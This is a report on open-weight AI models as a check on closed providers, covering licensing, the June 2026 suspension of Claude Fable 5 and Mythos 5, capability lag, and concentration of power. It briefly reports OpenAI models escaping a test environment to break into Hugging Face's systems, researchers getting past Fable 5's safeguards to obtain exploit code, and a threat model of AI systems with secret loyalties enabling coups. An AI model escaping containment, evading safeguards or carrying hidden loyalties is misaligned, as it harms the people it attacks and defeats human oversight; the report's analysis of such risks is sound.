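# Open-weight AI models as a check on closed AI providers: censorship, modification and the pressure to release

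## What open-weight models are and who controls a model after release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Most people use closed models instead, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which run on computers that OpenAI, Anthropic or their chosen partners operate. Users send text to these models over the internet and receive text back, but they never receive the parameters.

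People want open-weight models for reasons of research, cost, privacy and national advantage, and also for a political reason. If a few companies own every capable model, they decide who may use AI, for what and at what price. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank, warns of "an overconcentration of power" in that case. Nathan Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists the same worry among the main motives of open-model supporters. Downloadable models are supposed to address this worry, since no company can take back or reprice a file on somebody else's disk. How much protection they give depends on what is in the file and who has the machines to run it.

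### From training to an answer

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that combines them with a user's text. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network loosely inspired by the brain, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science that more than 30 governments and international bodies helped to guide.

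Developers set a model's weights by training it in two stages. During pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge of the world but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers and what it refuses by giving it good answers to imitate, then rewarding some outputs and penalising others. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues.

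Once training ends, the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again. Running the model, called inference, reads the weights without changing them. Two people with the same file therefore have the same model.

### One question by two routes

Suppose a user types "What is 17 times 23?" into an app that uses a hosted model. The app puts the question in a short message, adds the model's name and a secret key that identifies the paying account, and sends the message to the provider's API. An API is the network interface through which customers' software reaches a model on someone else's servers. The provider checks the key, and it can also store the question, scan it with a filter and add its own instructions before it.

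Then the servers run the model. They cut the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and pass the tokens through the weights to find a likely next token. They add that token to the text and repeat the calculation until the answer is complete. The answer, 391, may go through another filter before the provider sends it to the user, and the provider charges the account for the tokens. The provider can intervene at any of these steps, and the user sees only the final text.

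The same question can also test a model that users run themselves. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, suggests it to people who have just installed Muse Glimmer, a model of about 30 billion parameters that Meta released in August 2026. The user downloads a 16.8-gigabyte file, small enough for a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and starts a free program called llama.cpp, which loads the weights and opens an API on the user's computer. The app sends its message to that local address, with no account or payment. The computer passes the tokens through the model's 52 layers, once for each new token, and returns 391. The question stays on the user's computer, and no network connection is needed after the download.

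The local program accepts messages in the format that OpenAI's API made common. Moving an app from a closed provider to a self-run model can therefore require little more than changing the address and model name, if the app does not depend on a feature that only the provider offers.

Much use of large open-weight models follows neither route exactly. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* reports analysts' view that few users will run it on their own machines, because of the cost. The rest need a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access, whether or not it trained the model. A host sees its customers' questions just as OpenAI or Anthropic would, but customers can choose among several hosts for the same model. Simon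 Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found seven companies offering Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter in the month of its release.

### Who holds which power

| Power | Closed model | Released weights, run by a host | Released weights, run by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing prompts | The developer or its chosen host | The host | Only the user |
| Setting the price | The developer | Each host, within the licence | Nobody; the user pays for hardware and electricity |
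| Refusing a customer | The developer | Each host, for its own service only | Nobody in practice, though a licence may forbid some uses |
| Changing behaviour overnight | The developer | The host, for its own service only | Only the user |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer | A host can drop it, and another can carry on | Nobody |
| Inspecting the model | The developer and any outsiders it admits | Anyone who downloads the weights | Anyone who downloads the weights |
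| Altering the model | The developer; customers only through tools it provides | Anyone who downloads the weights, but the host picks the version it serves | The user |

The theory needs the most care in the middle column. Most of the seven hosts that Willison found charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, even though each could in principle undercut the others. One early snapshot of one model isn't enough to settle whether hosts compete on price, but it does show that having several hosts doesn't guarantee different prices.

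Hugging Face encountered the power to refuse in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into its systems. As Brookings recounts, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's closed Claude models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because it resembled hacking. Hugging Face's account remained open, but it could not lift the restrictions built into the closed service. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in a compressed version made by the American chipmaker NVIDIA. That version is also a small example of the last row of the table, since NVIDIA had altered a model that another company had trained.

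Users have these powers partly because developers cannot repair the copies they have already released. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can correct it for every customer at once. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it.

Developers still decide what the weights contain before release, a large power that the table leaves out. Every copy keeps whatever refusals, omissions and slants the model learned in post-training until someone trains them out.

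### Open weights and open source

"Open source" means more than "downloadable", though companies and journalists often use it for any model that can be downloaded. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a separate definition for AI, under which anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make this possible, the developer must provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Publishing the weights alone does not meet the definition, however permissive the licence.

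The definition requires developers to publish only the training data they may lawfully share, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. They must also say where to find any other data that is public or for sale, and describe in detail data that nobody may pass on, such as medical records. Some critics want full access to all the data, arguing that outsiders cannot otherwise reproduce or audit a model. The organisation replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. That may well be right as a matter of licensing policy, but the critics' complaint still holds for anyone who wants to know what a model was trained on, because they have to take the description of withheld data on trust.

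Releases fall at different points on the scale. Kimi K3 is near the end where users get the weights and little else, and Willison notes that Moonshot consistently writes "open weight" rather than "open source". Muse Glimmer has a much freer licence, Apache 2.0, which is standard for open-source software, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced it as "open source". But Meta describes the training data in a single sentence, as public data, data from third parties and information from Meta's own products and services, which is too little detail for anyone to rebuild the model.

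NVIDIA's Nemotron models come closer. The white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) promised the weights, the training software, the recipes and all the data that NVIDIA has the right to redistribute. For the largest model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA (2026) published the training recipe and "major portions" of the data, and listed the datasets it had used. Nemotron is Lambert's prime example of a release between open weights and open source. Gaps in the published data would not disqualify it under the Initiative's definition if NVIDIA cannot lawfully share the missing parts and describes them fully. The licence also needs the Initiative's approval, which is undecided. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses OpenMDW-1.1, a licence that the Linux Foundation maintains for AI models. Michael Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, submitted it to the Initiative on the foundation's behalf in August 2026. In *How to Think About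 Open Weight Models*, the industry analyst firm RedMonk counted more than 90 messages in the ensuing debate and thought the application might fail.

OLMo 3, from the American research institute Ai2, is at the most open end of the range. According to the Interconnects newsletter article *Olmo 3*, it came with the full training data, the code, the logs, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* puts the main dataset at six trillion tokens. A researcher who finds an odd behaviour in OLMo 3 can search the training text for its source, which the published materials for Kimi K3 or Muse Glimmer do not allow. But the largest OLMo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, about a ninetieth as many as Kimi K3. Prominent models seldom come with as much material as OLMo 3. Mozilla's *The State of Open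 Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe the Initiative asks for. For now, the case for open models as a check on closed providers therefore rests mainly on models whose training outsiders cannot reconstruct.

### What a licence can still forbid

Publicly released weights can carry legal conditions. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page gives anyone the right, free of charge, to copy, modify and sell the model, but a hosting business above a certain revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it makes any commercial use of the weights. Companies that use the model only internally are exempt. Moonshot therefore keeps some influence over the kind of use described in the middle column of the table, where most users of such a large model will be.

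Other developers require products to display the model's name, or forbid particular uses. According to Lambert, the terms for the first three generations of Google's Gemma models even allowed Google to restrict use remotely, although it cannot do so for a copy on a disconnected computer. He adds that the naming rules have mostly not taken hold, and that courts have yet to test many of these conditions. Both the Open Source Initiative and RedMonk regard it as unsettled whether copyright covers weights. If it does not, a licence that relies on copyright has little force. In practice these conditions probably bind large hosts, which have revenue to lose and are easier to find and sue, far more than a person with a copy at home.

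### How the field reached this point

Early developers routinely published their models, as OpenAI did with GPT-1 in 2018. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 in February 2019, but the company withheld the full model over "concerns about malicious applications" and released a much smaller version instead. Nine months later, OpenAI published the full weights with *GPT-2 1.5B release*. GPT-3 stayed closed, and closed models became common as developers saw how much money they could make. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight language models begins with Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on a number of tests, and that month NVIDIA's market value briefly fell by more than half a trillion dollars. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language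 model since GPT-2. By 2026 the largest and best open-weight models were Chinese, with rare exceptions such as Nemotron. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI use, and its customers have already chosen to compare models, so the figure reflects the choices of such developers better than those of the public.

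That history raises three questions. Does releasing weights limit what AI companies can do to the people who depend on them, given the quality of open models and the hardware they need? What flaws or restrictions might the weights contain, since a developer's censorship or a hidden fault would reach everyone who downloads them? Will companies keep releasing models that cost so much to train?

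## How a downloadable copy limits the power of AI providers

The basic argument for open-weight models as a check on AI companies is that they give customers an alternative. Customers without one have to put up with whatever their provider does. If they can switch to a copy that they or a host can run, a closed provider that raises prices, cuts customers off, reads their messages or quietly makes its model worse will lose some of them. A provider that expects such losses has a reason to behave better.

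Open-weight models limit a provider's power only if one of them is good enough for the job and the user can run it or find a host. Switching must also be less of a burden for the user than staying, and enough users must notice what the provider is doing and be willing to leave over it.

A made-up example shows how these conditions fit together. A firm gets $100,000 worth of work a month from a closed model. An open-weight model would do $80,000 worth and cost $30,000 a month to run, and the trouble of moving, spread over the life of the new system, comes to another $5,000 a month. Switching would leave the firm with a net gain of $45,000, so it will stay with the closed provider as long as staying is worth at least that much. The provider can therefore charge up to $55,000. In general:

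highest price = (value of closed model − value of open model) + cost of running the open model + cost of moving

If the firm had no alternative, the provider could charge nearly the full $100,000. If the open model improved until it did $95,000 worth of work, the limit would fall to $40,000. Treating the firm badly in other ways also lowers the limit. If the firm would pay $10,000 a month to stop the provider storing its prompts, a provider that stores them has to charge $10,000 less to keep the firm.

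Rival closed models also limit a provider's power, so falling prices can't be credited entirely to open weights. But a rival closed provider can later raise its own price, change its terms or fall under the same government order. A published file stays as good as it was on the day of release, and any company with enough machines can host it, subject to the licence.

### Surveillance, silent changes and what people read

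Within days of releasing its closed model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Anthropic had given customers several reasons to want an alternative. It required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, to detect and study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. It also limited the model's help with building competing language models. Ng (2026) wrote in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that Anthropic at first weakened the model's answers to people it detected doing such research, without telling them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5 curbs* that the company had aimed the limits at Chinese AI labs and that the fiercest complaints came from Western researchers. Anthropic kept the limits but soon agreed to tell users when it applied them.

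Customers don't leave a provider over a change they cannot see. People who run their own copy can compute a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file, to confirm at any time that the weights are the ones they downloaded. People who use an open model through a host have weaker protection, since the host could swap in a cheaper, compressed version, but they can send the same questions to another host and compare the answers. With Fable 5, public protest brought the change in three days, and nobody has shown that fear of losing customers to open models played a part.

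A hospital that wants to keep its prompts private gains little by moving from Anthropic to a company that hosts an open-weight model, because that company sees the prompts too. The hospital has to run the model itself, and the larger the model, the fewer organisations can do that.

The power to shape what people read is a different problem, because one person can do little about it by leaving. If a popular assistant slants its answers on an election, someone who switches to a local model still lives among millions of voters who did not. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reproduces a warning about this influence from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who spoke of proprietary systems that would "mediate everyone's digital diet". In *Open vs. Closed*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) hopes that published models and research will lead to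 many different models, so that no single one has much influence. He adds that outsiders can study an open model for bias and try to correct it, while "nobody has even a chance" of fixing a closed one. Both benefits are real, but the alternatives weaken the dominant assistant's influence only if people use them, and most people use whichever assistant is most readily available.

### The June 2026 loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

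Three days after Fable 5's release, the American government used the power to cut people off, in the clearest test of that power so far. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic gave only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) give the main dates.

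| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released both models | The public could use Fable 5, and selected partners Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | A government order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Anthropic disabled both models | No customers |
| June 26 | The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations | Those organisations only |
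| June 30 | The government lifted the controls | As before |
| July 1 | Anthropic restored access | Fable 5 users worldwide; customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds followed |

The order forbade access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It rested on export control law. The law firm Steptoe explains that giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans too. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier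 model.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic thought this too minor to justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers saw the order as punishment. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms letting the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its model was. Neither Anthropic nor its customers could prevent the loss of access.

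The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) listed several open models that those customers could fall back on for programming, all of which came out that week or earlier. Cohere's North Mini Code could run on a single data-centre chip. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code needed a server with many chips, since its weights took up roughly 595 gigabytes. Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers the day after the order and promised the weights for the following week. All of these models worked with popular coding tools, so a team could often switch without rebuilding its software. The New Stack concluded that businesses now had fallbacks good enough to keep working, although it named no company that had switched.

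The substitutes were worse than the model they replaced. On a test of long office projects, according to Tom's Hardware, Fable 5 had an Elo rating of 1,587, Opus 4.8 had 1,356 and GLM-5.2 had 1,266. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale these figures imply that Fable 5's work would beat GLM-5.2's about 86% of the time, and Opus 4.8's would beat it about 63% of the time. For many customers, the best substitute for Fable 5 was therefore Opus 4.8, which is also a closed Anthropic model, and they could have kept working even if there had been no open-weight models.

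Open weights were more useful as insurance against a wider order, which was easy to imagine that month. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. According to Steptoe, OpenAI first gave the top version to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. A European bank with accounts at both Anthropic and OpenAI could have lost access to both by order of the US government, but an open-weight model on the bank's own servers would have kept running.

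Publishing Fable 5's own weights would have changed more. Nobody could have disabled the copies on June 12, and customers could have kept the original version. Instead they got back a model with a new filter. The filter blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but by Anthropic's own account it also flags harmless coding requests more often. *Fable & Mythos, Export Control, and the Case for Openness*, from the French consultancy inno3, also argues that a model already available to everyone is in principle outside American export rules. No court has yet tested that argument on a model this capable.

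However, Anthropic had a reason not to publish Fable 5. The filters are separate programs that run alongside the model on Anthropic's servers, so a downloaded copy would lack them and be much closer to Mythos 5. Publishing it would have given a permanent copy to the people who lost Fable 5, but also to the people Anthropic was trying to keep away from Mythos 5.

Anthropic's tests also suggest that the order had a limited effect. Kimi K2.7 and several other models could identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Downloadable models thus limit the power of governments, as well as companies, to withdraw a capability, even when a government has a good reason to.

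### The commercial case and the companies that make it

Six weeks after the order, Microsoft led an open letter defending open-weight models. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 24, 2026) makes the commercial form of the argument. The signatories write that open weights create competition among model developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications. They also write that customers can keep control of their data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid being locked into one supplier. Relying on a few closed models, they add, creates "a small number of single points of failure", though they do not mention the example that had just occurred in June.

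*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 companies among the signatories, and nearly all of them stand to gain from what they recommend. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel make chips for running models. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave rent out computers, and Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten host models they did not have to train. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz back start-ups that would otherwise pay closed providers for every request. Economists call chips and cloud services complements of a model because demand for them rises when the model gets cheaper. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) uses the same logic to explain why a firm might give software away and earn money from support.

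These interests do not make the argument wrong. Cloud companies and their customers both want cheap models, but customers also want competition to lower the price of computing, while cloud companies would prefer less competition. The signatories ask the government to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, but they propose nothing that would limit the market power of the largest cloud companies. Amazon had another connection to the subject, since its researchers had produced the report that led to the shutdown of Fable 5.

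The signatories also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and want the law to target only unlawful uses of it. Distillation weakens closed providers' bargaining power because it is a cheap way for open models to catch up, which lowers the price closed providers can charge.

Anthropic did not sign. On July 27 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on its behalf. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He accepted that they give customers more control, and that they strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". That qualification fits the Fable 5 episode, in which open models could replace the closed one for much routine work but not for the hardest tasks.

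Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, tighter controls on chip sales to China, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the first two measures, which would slow some of the developers whose free models compete with its closed ones. Amodei says protecting American companies from competition has never been his goal. The two sides agree on most of the commercial argument and disagree more sharply about danger.

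### Exclusive AI as a source of political power

Besides high prices, some supporters of open models fear that a company, a faction or a government with AI far better than everyone else's could use it to take power, or to make its existing power impossible to challenge. This argument is at least a decade old. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described people who were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create human-level AI and choose its values, and noted that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness.

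*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways such a seizure could happen. People who attempt a coup have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Leaders could remove that obstacle by replacing those people with advanced AI systems loyal only to them. The heads of an AI project could also build secret loyalties into systems that the army or government later adopts. Or a few insiders could have exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in cyberattack, weapons design, strategy and persuasion, and use it to gain power until nobody could stop them.

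Open weights help most against exclusive access. If courts, opposition parties, newspapers and rival companies have models of similar ability, insiders lose much of their advantage in planning and persuasion. Publishing the weights also lets outsiders search them for secret loyalties, but this helps only if their methods can find what a developer has hidden. Publication does little to stop leaders from replacing soldiers with obedient machines, because they can start from an open model as easily as a closed one.

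Forethought proposes a narrower remedy than publishing model weights. It wants AI projects to share their best systems with several independent stakeholders, enforce rules against misuse and check for secret loyalties. It also wants governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider. Giving a legislature and a few independent auditors the same model as the executive would end the executive's exclusive access without making the model available to every criminal group. But someone would have to choose the recipients and could later remove them, and supporters of open weights do not trust anyone with that power.

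In his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on August 10, 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues for wide distribution of superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He applies the same reasoning to business and cybersecurity, and concludes that safety depends on a balance of power among many people and institutions with competing aims. In his view, the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

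The lawyer example assumes that having the same model makes two people equal. Two litigants with the same model could still be badly mismatched if one could afford to run a thousand copies for a month and the other could afford only one copy for an hour. Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg argues that police and armies will stay ahead of criminals because they will have more computing power to run the same models. By that reasoning, a government would also stay ahead of its peaceful opponents.

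Much of the distribution Zuckerberg describes would not involve open weights. Meta would offer personal agents to billions of people, with a free version and an auction for those who want more computing power. It promises a private mode in which even Meta could not see users' information. That would deal with surveillance, but Meta would still set the auction rules and could change or withdraw the agents when it chose. Zuckerberg does call open source a force against centralisation. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reported that Meta released Muse Glimmer the day his essay appeared, but offered its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 to developers only as a service. They also quoted Matt Lane of the advocacy group Fight for the Future, who agreed with Zuckerberg about open-source AI but objected that only Meta would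 benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.

The software writer Daly objects that Zuckerberg offers a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. Governments could also require independent audits, make companies liable for harm and pay for public research. These measures can work alongside open models, and some would restrain a provider even where no good open model exists. But they depend on a government willing to enforce them, so they offer less protection when the government is the threat.

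### Secret models, refusals and races

Amodei worries most about an authoritarian state building AI more powerful than America's and using it for military superiority or to repress its own people. He suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that developers train in secret and give only to China's army and security ministry. That danger is the same whether or not Chinese companies publish other models. The same is true of a secret model held by an American company or agency. Open weights limit what the holder of a secret model can do only if the published models are nearly as good, and the holder decides whether to publish the secret one.

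Stanley finds it hard to imagine one organisation or nation keeping such a breakthrough secret for very long, because researchers change jobs, publish papers and want credit for their discoveries. His argument is plausible for a commercial lab in California, where the law restricts agreements that stop employees joining competitors, but it is less reassuring about a military programme. Even a short period of exclusive control might be enough if the AI was very capable and its owner was ready to act.

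Bostrom pointed out that sharing knowledge to shorten that period also has a drawback. Openness may make it less likely that a small group monopolises the benefits of AI, but it could also narrow the gap between competitors. A developer that is a year ahead and needs six months to make a system safe can take that time and keep its lead. If openness cuts the lead to two months, taking the same precaution could lose it the race. Bostrom meant the prompt publication of code and scientific ideas, and releasing weights alone gives rivals less to build on. The effect should therefore be weaker for a typical open-weight model, though a developer that also publishes its training methods comes closer to what he described.

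Powerful institutions can use open models too, and sometimes a closed provider restrains them. In its dispute with the Pentagon, for example, Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and it held to that position even after the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk" in March. If Claude's weights had been public, the Pentagon could have downloaded them. A licence might have forbidden those uses, but Anthropic would have struggled to enforce it against a military running the model on secret computers.

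Defenders of openness can reply that one company's principles are a poor check, since another supplier may accept the terms, and Anthropic's chief executive may one day accept them too. Open models also help citizens, because journalists and campaigners can use them to analyse documents without a provider's permission or knowledge. Still, a surveillance agency has vastly more data and machines than a newspaper. Open models increase what both can do, and it is hard to say in general which gains more.

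### Who owns the machines

The most persistent objection to the whole argument concerns computing power. Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) make it at length in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature*. They found that a few companies dominate most of the inputs to a large AI system, which include data, labour, software frameworks and computing power as well as the model itself. They concluded that openness lets people inspect, reuse and extend a model but does not by itself reduce the concentration of power. Large companies can even benefit from openness, because what outsiders build on a framework such as Meta's PyTorch or Google's TensorFlow fits easily into its maker's products.

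Supporters of openness have noticed the same problem. A 2024 essay published by Chatham House, the London policy institute, called for spreading out power over AI as a policy goal comparable to antitrust. The essay also acknowledged that customers of AI services indirectly pay an even smaller group of cloud companies for computing power. After the June cut-off, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called for European computing power that does not simply go to American companies. A European firm that runs a Chinese open-weight model on an American cloud does not depend on Anthropic, but an American order to the cloud company could still stop it from running the model.

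The objection is strongest against the political argument, where the amount of computing power may decide who wins. Zuckerberg accepts this when he discusses AI that improves itself. He writes that one such system could become so efficient that, with a fraction of the world's computers, it would have more effective intelligence than everyone else combined. His answer is that Meta and other companies that share his aims should build enough data centres to stay competitive, while devoting most of their capacity to what people ask for. This answer relies on a few very large companies keeping one another in check, and published weights hardly figure in it.

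The objection is weaker for ordinary commercial use. Training a leading model takes an enormous cluster of chips, but a customer leaving a closed provider only needs enough chips to run a finished model. Many companies in many countries rent out such machines, and a smaller model can run on a single chip. Moving a file from one cloud to another is also easier than replacing a model that only one company has. The customer still depends on a supplier, but one with more competitors. Competition among clouds lowers the cost of running the open model, and by the formula for the highest price, that lowers what the closed provider can charge.

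Widder, Whittaker and West's objection applies again when the model needs replacing. A customer can run today's weights for years, but only a developer with a large cluster can train a successor. Many people still have Meta's 2023 LLaMA on disk, but it does very little to restrain a provider in 2026 because hardly any customer would leave a current closed model for it.

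## How close open models are to closed ones, and what it takes to run them

Researchers measure how far open models are behind closed ones by capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and the first open-weight model matching it.

### Measuring the lag in days

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which scores old and new models on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he took the day its weights became public and looked back for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

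Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3, scored 337, and its weights came out on November 4, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, so:

lag at release = November 4 − September 1 = 64 days

By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without an open-weight model better than K3.1 Pro. The lag grows by one day each day until such a model appears, so a figure from release day shows an open model at its most competitive.

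The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 when its weights came out on December 1. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 175 days earlier, on June 9. A company that refuses to use Chinese models therefore has to accept an alternative about three months older.

Both figures measure how long open developers took to close past gaps. On December 3 the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and nobody yet knows how long an open-weight model will take to match it.

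They also leave out models that developers have finished but not released. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. It estimates that Anthropic waited about 114 days to release its Mythos model, assuming that training ended in mid-February. If Anthropic took as long to release Fable 5.1, K3.1 Pro was 178 days behind what Anthropic had in-house, minus the time Moonshot spent preparing its own release. Unreleased models matter to anyone who fears that a developer will use its best model to gain power, though customers choosing between products can ignore them.

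### Why other measures give longer lags

Most other measurements of the lag are longer than Raschka's 64 days. The research group Epoch AI publishes two indexes in *Open-weight models*, a general one that combines many tests and a separate one for cybersecurity. Two government bodies run their own tests. Results from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) appear in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

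| Source | What the tests cover | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Epoch AI | General ability | The best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Digital Watch | General ability, as tested by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
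| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | The best tested, September 2026 | About 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure the gap at different times. Epoch AI's average includes weeks when the latest open model was no longer new, while Raschka's 64 days is for one model on the day it was released. General indexes are also too imprecise to measure a gap of weeks. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the 158.2 it gave GPT-5.5, a leading closed model released the same week.

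The gap also depends on the kind of task. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. Still, a model can lag further in a particular field than it does in general. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release by Raschka's general measure, but UK AISI and CAISI found that it performed "significantly below" the newest closed models on cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

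Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open models. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can easily raise their scores on a public test by training a model on very similar tasks. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this. PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language.

| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
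|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS AIME 2025, school competition mathematics | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairing software | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| ExploitBench, attacking a browser engine | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| PortBench, rewriting programs | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. PortBench's secrecy can't fully explain this result, because GLM-5.2 also trails badly on ExploitBench, which is public. The gaps appear on the hard tests, while the science and mathematics tests are so easy that current models all score near the top and any difference in ability is hidden.

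CAISI also switched off the outer safeguards on the closed models to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. The practical gap between open and closed models is therefore smaller than the table shows for a security team whose requests a closed model often refuses, as happened to Hugging Face in July.

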